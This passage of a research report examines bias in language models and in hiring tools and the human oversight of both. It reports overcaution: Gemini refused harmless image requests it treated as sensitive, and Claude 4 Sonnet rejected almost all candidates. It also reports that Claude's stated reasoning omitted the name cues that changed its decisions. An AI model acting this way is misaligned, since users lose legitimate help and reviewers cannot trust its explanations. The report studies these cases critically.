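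The newest model in Hofmann's study was GPT-4. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested later models by adding a college alumni group to otherwise anonymous résumés. The group was from either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Several recent models that anyone can download favoured the applicants from Howard and Morehouse. These models still reacted to an indirect sign of race, but in the opposite direction from the one Hofmann's study would suggest. The résumés did not test dialect, so the result leaves open whether the prejudice against the dialect has gone.

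### What a near-perfect score establishes

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) began with GPT-4, which seemed to have no bias left. They gave it the questions from the stereotype benchmark BBQ that don't contain enough information to answer. One such question might describe an old man and a young man at a bank and ask which one forgot his password. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98 percent of the time. It also treated groups almost identically in 70 yes-or-no decisions.

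The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair words with groups. They gave the model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two group labels next to each. Their score is

bias = (share of group A's words that fit A's stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit B's stereotype) − 1

In one typical answer, GPT-4 wrote "girl" next to seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" next to seven others, five of them in science and mathematics. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43, whereas random labelling would average 0. When the labels were "black" and "white", GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, which gives the maximum score of 1.

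Across eight models and more than 33,000 prompts, Bai and colleagues found bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested. The scores probably exaggerate some of that bias. "Black" and "white" have gloomy and cheerful meanings in English unrelated to race, and the bias was smaller, though still present, when the researchers used African and Arab names. The task also turns slight leanings into large scores, because a model that is only 51 percent inclined to pair "girl" with "literature" can still do so every time.

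The second experiment, on decisions, is better evidence of possible harm. The model first wrote short profiles of two people, then decided who should get which role. When the roles were an executive job and a secretarial job, GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate than the Black candidate for the executive job. The models again showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though it was weaker than in the word lists, and they refused to answer about a fifth of the time. The models tended to favour gay candidates, so not every bias went against the minority.

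These results are consistent with the BBQ score, because a BBQ question lets the model decline to choose, whereas the job question offers two people and two jobs. A near-perfect score on the BBQ questions that lack information shows that a model seldom guesses from group membership when it can answer that it doesn't know. That is useful in a chatbot asked which of two suspects is guilty, but it doesn't show what the model will do when it has to rank people. A program that answered every question with "not enough info" would score 100 percent on this part of BBQ, so the benchmark also includes questions that do give the answer. High scores also make it hard to compare models. Once one model reaches 98 percent, its successor can gain at most two points, however much fairer it is.

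Developers still run BBQ. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes it along with a test of political even-handedness. Anthropic also reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Refusal rates help in interpreting a bias score, because a model can avoid stereotypes by refusing to discuss the groups involved.

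In their survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) found that research on reducing covert, or implicit, bias was still limited. *Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which corrections aimed at explicit bias sometimes left implicit associations unchanged.

### Anti-bias instructions in a realistic hiring prompt

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction could remove race and gender bias from a model's decisions. Karvonen and Marks repeated such tests and then made the prompts more like an employer's. They used real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and told each model to decide whom to interview. They tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a long statement of fairness principles.

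In the simple version, the instructions worked, with gaps in interview rates close to zero on average over the four. The researchers then kept the instructions but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B, a downloadable model, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's company details and had to answer yes or no.

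Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning first made the gap disappear, but also telling them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates brought it back. For the top-10-percent test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone. The gap reached 15 points in the worst combination of model, instruction and company details.

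How serious such a gap is depends on how many applicants the employer interviews. If the model selects 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, the impact ratio is 0.83, just above the four-fifths threshold. If it selects 20 and 10 percent, the gap is still ten points but the ratio is 0.5. Employers often interview only a small share of applicants, so the selective prompt is more worrying.

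Wherever Karvonen and Marks found gaps, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Bai found the reverse for GPT-4 in the executive and secretary test, and Bano and Zowghi found that GPT-4 and Copilot favoured male software engineers. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the contrast. Karvonen and Marks had models judge one candidate at a time, while Bai had them divide a better and a worse job between two people.

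The other obvious explanation is overcorrection, with training or instructions against discrimination pushing the models too far. Karvonen and Marks tested one version of this idea, suspecting that phrases on Meta's careers page such as "people from all backgrounds" caused the gap, but it was about as large after they deleted the phrases. All their main tests included an anti-bias instruction, so the results can't show whether the instruction helped cause the gap or merely failed to prevent it. In either case, a recruiter who assumed that the tool discriminated against Black applicants, and adjusted its results upwards for them, would widen the gap.

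The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. A recruiter who checks one recommendation at a time would see an ordinary reason for each and no sign of the bias.

Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the numbers a model calculates internally as it reads. They first ran it on texts about people of different groups and averaged the numbers for each group. The difference between two averages gives a direction, much like the line from "she" to "he" in Gonen and Goldberg's word vectors. During each hiring decision, a program then moves the model's numbers to the midpoint along that direction:

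v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Here v is the model's original list of numbers, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages on that direction. If texts about men average 4 on the gender direction and texts about women average −2, b is 1, and the program gives every candidate a value of 1. A simpler version that set the value to zero stopped some models from giving usable answers.

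The midpoint version reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. It also reduced the bias in favour of Howard and Morehouse applicants, even though the researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of artificial examples. It lowered the four models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

Gonen and Goldberg showed that removing a direction can leave the associations between words in place, and Karvonen and Marks don't claim to have erased these associations. They measure whether the interview decision changes, which matters more to an applicant. But an employer using a closed commercial model cannot apply the method. The tests also covered only Black and white, male and female candidates, and mostly left out the job description.

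### How Google's correction went wrong

The best-known overcorrection involved Google's Gemini chatbot, which gained the ability to generate images of people in early February 2024. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained that the company wanted to avoid problems that earlier image generators had caused, such as sexually explicit pictures, and wanted the feature to work for users all over the world. Someone who asks for pictures of football players or a person walking a dog may not want everyone shown to have the same ethnicity. Google therefore tuned the feature to show a range of people.

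Raghavan said the tuning did not allow for requests that clearly should not produce a range of people. He said the model also became much more cautious than Google had intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) lists the results that angered people, including Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to show white people. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted the model to refuse images of any group.

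The pictures spread widely within days. According to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, Google stopped Gemini from generating people on Thursday, 22 February, and Raghavan gave his explanation the next day. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned. He didn't explain how the tuning worked or how many pictures were wrong, so we can't tell from this case how common the errors were.

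The aim was reasonable, but Google had applied the correction whether or not a request called for it. By Raghavan's standard, a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce a white veterinarian, and a request about a historical setting should produce people who fit it. The tuning would have passed a test that asked only for dog walkers and football players. Turning the correction off for historical requests would not be enough either. Most scientists in 1900 were men, but a model that drew only men would leave out Marie Curie.

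### The US order against "woke AI"

Critics saw the Gemini pictures as proof that companies use bias correction to impose their politics. The US government adopted that view in a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. Without naming Google, the order cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It blames training that put "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) ahead of accuracy.

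The order defines DEI in AI broadly. The definition covers distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how often racial groups or the sexes appear in outputs, and discriminating by race or sex. It also covers building in concepts such as systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism". Federal agencies may buy only language models whose developers followed two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty.
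- Ideological neutrality: a model must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgements unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

The order covers only what the government buys. A company can meet the disclosure condition by publishing its instructions to the model, its specifications or its test results. If an agency cancels a contract because the company broke these terms and did not fix the breach, the company pays for removing the model.

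The order has a serious argument behind it. Deciding how many women should appear in pictures of bosses is partly a political judgement, and a few employees make it for users who never agreed to it and may not know about it. The Gemini case supports the complaint about hidden judgements particularly well, because people who asked for Vikings got pictures that reflected the company's idea of representation instead.

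The order doesn't treat every correction as political, however, since it lists discrimination by race or sex as a fault. The hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found would therefore count against a model under both the order and the usual definition of social bias. A conflict is more likely over the kind of association that Bai measured. A developer has to recognize something like unconscious bias in order to correct it, but the order names that concept as an ideology to keep out of models. It doesn't explain how to distinguish testing for such a bias from building the concept into a model.

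*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) is later guidance from the director of the White House budget office on how agencies should apply the principles. Its version of the neutrality principle omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must obtain a company's rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model and its tests, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They may also ask for more, including the results of bias tests that use pairs of political prompts. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, objects that the guidance lets companies evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny.

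The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then drafted its own contract clause. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of it, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops that phrase, along with the ban on partisan judgements (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Companies must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factually. The government may still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use at any time.

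The GSA clause took effect on 19 October 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. In a memo a day later, the Pentagon reminded its buyers that the White House rules are mandatory and gave them template contract language. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the templates still refer to the unbiased AI principles, so the two agencies ask for neutrality in different words.

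Measuring neutrality is also difficult. The usual method is another paired test, in which a tester asks for help with opposing political positions and compares the answers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis, and gives results for six models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models, graded the answers. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the grader. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed even though one of them, while polite, did not do what the user had asked.

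According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 with 500 prompts and its own rulebook, and acknowledged that the industry has no agreed definition of political bias. Without an agreed definition, a neutrality score measures how well a model meets one company's standard.

### Whether an uncorrected model is neutral

The main reply to the order is that leaving a model uncorrected is also a choice. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* notes that the previous administration's order on AI warned that careless use of such systems had "reproduced and intensified existing inequities". If that is right, a developer who does nothing lets those inequities continue.

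Suppose women make up 35 percent of a country's managers but only 20 percent of the managers in a model's training pictures. If the model matches those pictures without correction, 20 of every 100 managers it draws will be women. Raising that number to 35 makes its pictures more accurate, so the order's principle of truth-seeking supports that correction. Raising it to 50 needs another argument, for example that pictures influence which careers girls consider. People can reasonably disagree about that argument, and a developer who accepts it should say so openly.

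The reply therefore shows that an untouched model isn't neutral, but it doesn't justify every correction. Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, for example, were obviously wrong, even without a theory of representation.

A second difficulty is that equal treatment sometimes isn't fair. A paired test counts any difference between two answers as a possible fault, but some differences are correct. If a man and a woman of the same age ask what to tell a hospital before an X-ray, only the woman may need to mention a possible pregnancy. The program in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* allows for such cases by having a second model judge each set of answers. It counts a difference as bias only if the user didn't ask for it and the group is irrelevant to the question. Taking a person's group into account can also correct an unfairness, as in Kleinberg's example of the college that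 knows teachers write weaker letters for Black pupils.

Almost any stereotype can pass as a relevant difference. For example, a man and a woman with the same experience might ask a chatbot what salary to request in an industry that pays women 10 percent less. Suggesting $90,000 to her and $100,000 to him would accurately reflect the market, but it would also help keep her pay low. It would be better to suggest $100,000 to both and warn her about the pay gap. The difference between the groups is real, as in the X-ray example, but it justifies giving her more information rather than a lower figure.

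## Experiments with people reviewing biased recommendations

If training and instructions leave some bias in a model, a person who reviews its recommendations may still catch it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems partly for this reason, and many employers already have people check what their software recommends. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21 percent of companies rejected applicants without human review. Experiments are a good way to test whether reviewers catch bias, because researchers can control how biased the recommendations are and compare people who see them with people who don't.

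### How reviewers misuse advice

Algorithm aversion is when people reject a program's advice even though it is better than their own judgement. It is the opposite of automation bias, in which people follow a program even when it is wrong. One visible mistake can cause algorithm aversion. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) cites work by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people overreacted to a single poor recommendation. The paper also describes an experiment in which researchers guarded against this by telling workers beforehand that the AI was right 85 percent of the time and sometimes missed images that look easy.

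Selective reliance means following advice that fits one's own view and overriding advice that doesn't. Suppose a fair program compares 100 pairs of applicants, each a man and a woman with equal qualifications, and recommends 50 men and 50 women. A recruiter who expects men to do better accepts all 50 recommendations for men but overrides 10 of the 50 for women. The company then interviews 60 men and 40 women, an impact ratio of 0.67. Because the recruiter accepted 90 percent of the recommendations, a manager who looked only at the number of overrides would have little reason to suspect bias.

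Human review can therefore fail if reviewers trust a biased program too much to correct it, or if they trust a fair program so little that they make its results worse.

### Following mild and severe bias

Wilson and colleagues tested the first of these requirements. They recruited 528 people in the United States through an online platform to screen applicants for 16 occupations. Half were high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, with average pay of $110,000 to $135,000 a year, and half were low-status jobs such as housekeeper, at $30,000 to $35,000. Each screening worked as follows:

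1. The participant read a job description and five résumés. Two belonged to white men and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and these four candidates were about equally qualified. Names and student or heritage associations indicated race.
2. The fifth candidate lacked the qualifications. He helped to disguise the purpose of the study and exposed participants who weren't paying attention.
3. The participant had four minutes to read everything, then chose three people to interview. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two men from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got two places.

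Participants did this four times, first without advice and then, in random order, with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice. The researchers simulated the advice. Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate, while severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models favoured white candidates, then used either those rates or the same rates in favour of non-white candidates. They discarded screenings in which someone chose the unqualified candidate or which were affected by a mistake in the advice, leaving 1,526 screenings.

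The table gives the percentage of screenings in which the advice, and then the participants, favoured white candidates.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49 | – | 41 |
| Neutral | 50 | 49 | 50 | 54 |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74 | 75 | 77 | 70 |
| Moderate bias for non-white candidates | 26 | 25 | 24 | 23 |
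| Severe bias for white candidates | 100 | 90 | 100 | 85 |
| Severe bias for non-white candidates | 0 | 9 | 0 | 14 |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, people chose fairly evenly between white and non-white candidates. For low-status jobs, the 41 percent without advice is not significantly different from the 54 percent with neutral advice. With moderate bias, people favoured white candidates about as often as the program did. They resisted severe bias a little but still went along with it in 85 to 91 percent of screenings. The shifts under severe bias were all statistically significant, but some of those under moderate bias were not.

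The 90 percent figure is the share of screenings in which participants chose two white men and one other man, not the share of places that went to white candidates. If they chose one white man and two others in the remaining 10 percent, the selection rates are 95 percent for white candidates and 55 percent for the others. The impact ratio is then 0.58, well under the four-fifths threshold. The lowest ratio this design allows is 0.5, because participants had to choose at least one of the two other candidates in every screening.

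This isn't quite automation bias, because every candidate the program recommended could do the job, so no individual recommendation was wrong. A participant with four equally good résumés had little reason to reject the program's suggestion. The experiment is strong evidence that biased recommendations can decide choices between similarly qualified applicants, but it doesn't show that people would pass over a clearly better applicant because a program recommended someone else.

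Participants also couldn't have detected the moderate bias, since each of them saw only one set of moderately biased advice. Someone has to look at many recommendations together to see that a program favours white candidates three times in four, just as no one could have seen the hiring gaps that Karvonen and Marks found from a single decision.

Severe bias was visible in one screening, and some people reacted to it, but mainly when it matched a familiar stereotype. In an exploratory analysis, Wilson and colleagues looked at participants who said the recommendations hadn't been important to them. Severe bias that favoured white men for well-paid jobs and non-white men for badly paid ones changed these participants' choices by 4 points on average, compared with 49 points for severe bias in the opposite direction. Thinking poorly of the advice did little to protect people from its influence,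 and their hiring experience did not help to predict their choices.

All the qualified candidates had men's names and only race varied, so the results don't cover gender or any difference between the treatment of Black women and Black men.

### Taking a bias test first

The experiment also included an implicit association test, of the kind that Bai and colleagues adapted for language models. In the original version for people, words or pictures appear on a screen and the person sorts them by pressing one of two keys. In one round, one key is for white people and high status, and the other is for Black people and low status. In a later round, the pairs are swapped. Someone who sorts faster in the first round presumably associates white people with high status. The test takes about five minutes, and many employers use something like it in training on unconscious bias.

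Some participants took the test before screening résumés and others took it afterwards. Those who took it first made choices that were less in line with stereotypes. They favoured Black and Hispanic candidates about 13 percent more for high-status jobs, and Asian candidates about 13 percent less for low-status jobs.

The University of Washington's announcement of the study states the 13 percent drop in bias more firmly than the evidence supports. Across the whole experiment, the order of the tasks affected how people treated high-status and low-status jobs, and this effect is unlikely to be due to chance. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the 13 percent drop is only a trend. In some comparisons, the test reversed the gap between high-status and low-status jobs instead of closing it, which may be an overcorrection.

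It is also unclear why the test affected people's choices. Participants' scores didn't predict their choices, and Wilson and colleagues found no significant evidence that the test's effect depended on the kind of advice participants received. The test may have just reminded them about stereotypes right before they chose. If so, a one-line reminder might work as well, and the effect of either might fade after people review many résumés.

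### Professionals with a fair and an unfair program

The largest experiment with professionals who hire and lend comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Unlike Wilson's study, it tested both whether people would correct a biased program and whether they would trust a fair one.

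The applicants were drawn from 528 members of the public who had done two artificial tasks. They added up numbers for five minutes, then played a game in which they received a small loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one person from each pair. They were shown each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and an interview score based on a questionnaire. HR professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the person they chose had repaid more.

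One group of professionals had no AI. A second had advice from a "generic" program that used all six characteristics and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The third had advice from a "fair" program that didn't use gender or nationality, the same correction the engineer tried in the football and netball example. The researchers had first tried a more sophisticated method, but it couldn't protect both characteristics at once. Leaving out the two characteristics lowered the programs' accuracy from about 91 to 85 percent, according to Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues' conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

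The researchers were open about the programs and told people using the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so a professional might see two plus signs beside "male" for one applicant and two minus signs beside "female" for the other.

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, choosing a woman over an otherwise equal man about 54 percent of the time. This preference came from the HR professionals, as the bankers showed no significant preference by gender. The professionals also favoured applicants from their own country, by about 3.5 percentage points above an even chance. Each step up in the interview score was worth about 3 points, so the biases were about as large as the effect of a slightly better interview.

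When they used AI, the professionals followed the fair and generic programs equally often, but not very often. Even when a program graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. They also rated the two programs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which one they were using.

The fair program brought men and women close to even, though the gap was only about four points to begin with, and it did not change the Germans' bias against Italians. The generic program pushed choices against Italians and towards men. The conference paper concludes that it replaced a bias against men with one against women. The longer report's detailed results support this only for male professionals, and the report describes the overall effect as a reduction in the bias against men. If that description is right, the program's strong preference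 for men made the outcome more even by cancelling out some of the professionals' preference for women.

The next table shows how well the chosen applicants did, and how well they would have done if the professionals had always followed the advice.

| Average result | No AI | Fair program | Generic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums solved, person chosen | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved, person the program recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |
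| Repaid on a loan of 100, person chosen | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repaid on a loan of 100, person the program recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |

The last column shows a tradeoff between fairness and performance here, since the generic program picked better performers than the fair one. Neither program helped the professionals, who did no better than chance. The programs' advantage may be exaggerated because the researchers did not test them on a separate set of applicants.

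Gaudeul and colleagues interpret these results as algorithm aversion, but another possible explanation is that participants weren't paying attention. Without AI, the applicants' characteristics and their similarity to the professional explained only about 3 percent of the variation in choices, so many of the choices may have been close to random. A tired or bored participant who clicks through 12 pairs will ignore good and bad advice alike. As with the careless reviewer in the earlier table, this reduces the effect of a program's bias but also loses the benefit of its accuracy.

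Evidence for selective reliance is mixed. Professionals who said beforehand that they preferred women, or Italians, did choose them more often, so personal preferences still affected decisions when the program was fair. But these preferences had about the same influence with either program as with none. This weakens the researchers' initial concern that prejudiced reviewers would use accurate advice as a baseline and adjust it more precisely to suit themselves. However, the generic program swayed men towards male applicants more than it swayed women. The report gives contradictory results for nationality, with the program influencing Italians more in one passage and Germans more in another.

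### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals, who distinguished their own biases from those of their employer and of society. They saw their job as representing the employer's point of view, and they put it ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. People who want to keep their jobs are likely to do this, so a company can't expect its reviewers to correct a bias that fits the company's own habits.

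The interviewees also wanted to know what to look for when deciding whether to override the program. They thought they were better than AI at judging a particular person's situation and doubted that a program could rate an interview. But they rarely found out whether their decisions or the program's had been right, and without that feedback a reviewer can keep overriding good advice.

Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend setting guidelines on when to override, giving reviewers a way to record their reasons, and showing them data on their own performance and biases. A company could allow overrides based on information the program didn't have, such as a reference, and have a second person check any override for which the reviewer gives no such reason. The interviewees were volunteers, so their answers can't show how many of the 1,411 participants would have agreed, and the experiment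 didn't test any of these remedies.

### Reviewers who did reduce the bias

In some cases a reviewer and a program are less biased together than either is alone. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, gave online workers eight short biographies with the job titles removed. Four described people in one occupation, such as surgeon, and four described people in a similar one, such as physician, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. The workers had to find the four people in the first occupation, either alone or with a program's recommendations, which they could ignore.

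One program was a neural network, and another was a simpler "bag of words" model, which scores a text by its words and ignores their order. A third recommended people at random. The measure of bias was the percentage of women in the right occupation whom the workers or program found, minus the same percentage for men, so a positive number favours women. A † marks gaps that are unlikely to be due to chance.

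| Occupation | Workers alone | Neural network alone | Workers with neural network | Bag of words alone | Workers with bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | 9† | 11† | 3 | 23† | 15† |
| Teacher | 10† | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Physician | −2 | 9† | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Surgeon | −6 | −7† | −3 | −16† | −16† |

The most encouraging result was for paralegals. Workers alone and the neural network alone each favoured women by about 10 points, but workers using the network's recommendations showed no significant bias. With the bag-of-words model, workers kept a bias towards female paralegals and developed one towards male surgeons.

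The workers' corrections made the neural network's results fairer but less accurate. The network alone found 87 percent of the paralegals, while workers who used it found only 68 percent. Careless overrides could explain some of the improvement in fairness, since they also shrink gaps. They can't explain all of it, because workers who used the network were more accurate than workers without it, who found 60 percent. Workers who used the network were also fairer than those without it.

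Peng and colleagues also measured how often the workers' decisions matched a program's mistakes, which is closer to a direct test of automation bias. Workers matched the neural network's mistakes 50 to 66 percent of the time, depending on the occupation, and the rate was about the same for random advice. They matched the bag-of-words program's mistakes 70 to 81 percent of the time. The screen always looked the same and gave no explanation of the advice. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that the simpler bag-of-words program's choices made more intuitive sense to people, which would mean that advice can be harder to resist when it is easy to understand.

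So an employer can't assume that reviewers who did well with one program will do well with the next version. Both programs in the experiment are very simple by current standards, and reviewers might agree more often with a chatbot that produces fluent arguments for its choice than they did with either program.

### Balanced shortlists

Another way to help reviewers is to change the list they choose from. *What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier experiment in which more than 4,900 online workers looked at eight fictional candidates and picked four to recommend to a friend. The researchers assigned men's and women's names to the profiles at random, so any consistent preference had to come from gender. They tested 14 occupations with lists that were 25, 50 or 75 percent women.

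When half the list were women, the researchers found no overall bias in ten occupations, including plumber, orthopaedic surgeon and software engineer. Bias persisted in the other four. Women made up 60 percent of the obstetrician-gynaecologists chosen and 58 percent of the nannies, but 45 percent of the dermatologists. The average for urologists was close to even, at 47 percent, but 6 of 100 participants chose no women at all, when only one or two would be expected to by chance. Changing the proportion of women on the list did not remove the preference for women as nannies and obstetrician-gynaecologists.

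The successes don't necessarily mean that balanced lists changed reviewers' minds. Suppose a reviewer ignores gender and picks four of eight candidates. On average, the reviewer will choose one woman from a list with two women and two from a list with four, so each woman has a one-in-two chance either way. In seven of the occupations, including plumber and software engineer, reviewers showed no bias even with the lopsided lists, so balancing the lists there corrected a shortage of women on them rather than prejudice in the reviewers. That is still worth doing if a program has unfairly left qualified women off the list, but it can't increase the number of women in a trade such as plumbing, where they made up 3.5 percent of workers.

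For some occupations, male and female reviewers tended to have opposite preferences, which didn't show in the average. This gives some support to Isele's case for mixed teams. However, a mixed team helps the individual applicant only if several people judge each application, since otherwise the result depends on which reviewer gets it.

The task may also exaggerate some of the bias. Someone recommending a gynaecologist to a friend may be thinking of the friend's comfort as a patient, and many participants said they were. A hospital appointing a doctor would have to decide whether patients' preferences justify its choice.

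### Warnings, explanations and blind first judgements

Gaudeul's professionals received a warning before they began, but they still followed the discriminatory program at least as often as the fair one. A more specific message at the moment of decision may do better. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole, the early release of prisoners. Participants judged cases unaided, with an AI recommendation, and with the recommendation plus a visual display of the AI's ethnic bias. The order varied between participants, so practice alone shouldn't favour one condition. The researchers also removed the known bias from their historical records before building the cases, which helped them separate the participants' own bias from bias in the data.

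As the title indicates, the display made decisions fairer. It compares the AI's treatment of ethnic groups with an outside standard of fairness, whereas the plus and minus signs in Gaudeul's experiment showed what the program preferred and left people to judge whether that was acceptable. Somebody still has to choose the standard, which was the difficulty with COMPAS. Such a display also requires a developer who has measured the bias and is willing to show it to users, and that developer may do better to fix the program.

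In a blind first judgement, the reviewer makes a choice before seeing the AI's recommendation, then sees it and may change their mind. *Barriers to AI Adoption* used this sequence because it shows precisely how often people adopt a recommendation. It would also let an employer see which applicants gain and lose when reviewers change their minds. If reviewers first choose 50 men and 50 women, then 60 men and 40 women after seeing the recommendations, the AI has shifted their choices toward men.

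The method's effect on bias depends on how fair the first judgement is. Wilson's participants chose fairly evenly on their own, so sticking to their first choices would have protected applicants from a biased program. But Peng's workers favoured female teachers on their own, so doing the same would have kept a bias that the neural network helped to remove. Reviewers whose first choices are recorded also know that someone is tracking how much they rely on AI, which may change what they do.

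*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, calls for experiments that compare people working alone, people shown only a prediction, and people shown a prediction with supporting evidence. It also recommends recording how long decisions take, how often reviewers correct the system, and how serious the remaining errors are. Most of the experiments above measured only part of this, and none followed the same reviewers for weeks to see whether the benefit of a warning or a bias test lasts.

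### What the laboratory leaves out

Nobody in the hiring experiments got or lost a job. Wilson's participants received $8.65 for about 25 minutes, whatever they decided. Gaudeul's professionals had a little at stake, since their pay depended on one of their choices and the applicants they chose received a few euros. But a bad choice couldn't lead to a lawsuit or a year with an unsuitable colleague. Higher stakes might make people check advice more carefully, but they might also make people follow it, because a manager who overrides the program and is wrong will have to explain why.

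The time available could also help or hinder reviewers. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified résumé to match the time pressure of real screening, which encourages people to accept suggestions. Recruiters with longer to think may do better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of a working recruitment platform, found fairer results where people deliberated more. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* treats human review as weak evidence of safety unless the reviewers have the time, authority and information to correct the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly distinguishes oversight that improves decisions from a "symbolic gesture", and calls only the first meaningful.

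The participants also worked alone. In a company, a colleague might point out that a shortlist is all men, or might prefer one that is. Gaudeul's interviews suggest that the employer's wishes strongly influence decisions, and an anonymous online task removes most of that influence.

Recruiters' knowledge of the applicant may matter most. Gaudeul's professionals chose between rows of characteristics, and Wilson's participants chose between four résumés that the researchers had selected for their similar quality. With so little to distinguish the candidates, gender, nationality or a program's suggestion can easily sway the decision. A real recruiter can telephone a former employer or notice in an interview that someone knows the work, and may then have a good reason to disagree with the program. But in an interview, a prejudiced recruiter can also react to the applicant's accent, face or handshake.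 Caliskan, one of Wilson's co-authors, says in the University of Washington's announcement that getting access to real hiring data is "almost impossible" because it is so sensitive, so the researchers simulated it.

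## Records from recruitment, child welfare and courts

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, has the kind of real hiring data that Wilson and colleagues could not get. Its recruiters look for candidates on behalf of employers, and since 2023 an AI program has suggested candidates to them before they search. Child welfare agencies and courts in the United States have also recorded what people did with a program's advice. In most cases nobody assigned the advice at random, so the cause of a change is harder to identify than in a laboratory.

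### Recruiters at Jobindex

Kaya and Bogers, in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 jobs that Jobindex's recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Each job went roughly like this:

1. The program compared the job advertisement with a database of more than 180,000 CVs and listed the 100 best matches.
2. The recruiter either assessed candidates on the list or skipped it.
3. The recruiter searched the database by keyword, location, education and other filters.
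4. The recruiter contacted the chosen candidates, about 23 on average, to tell them about the job.

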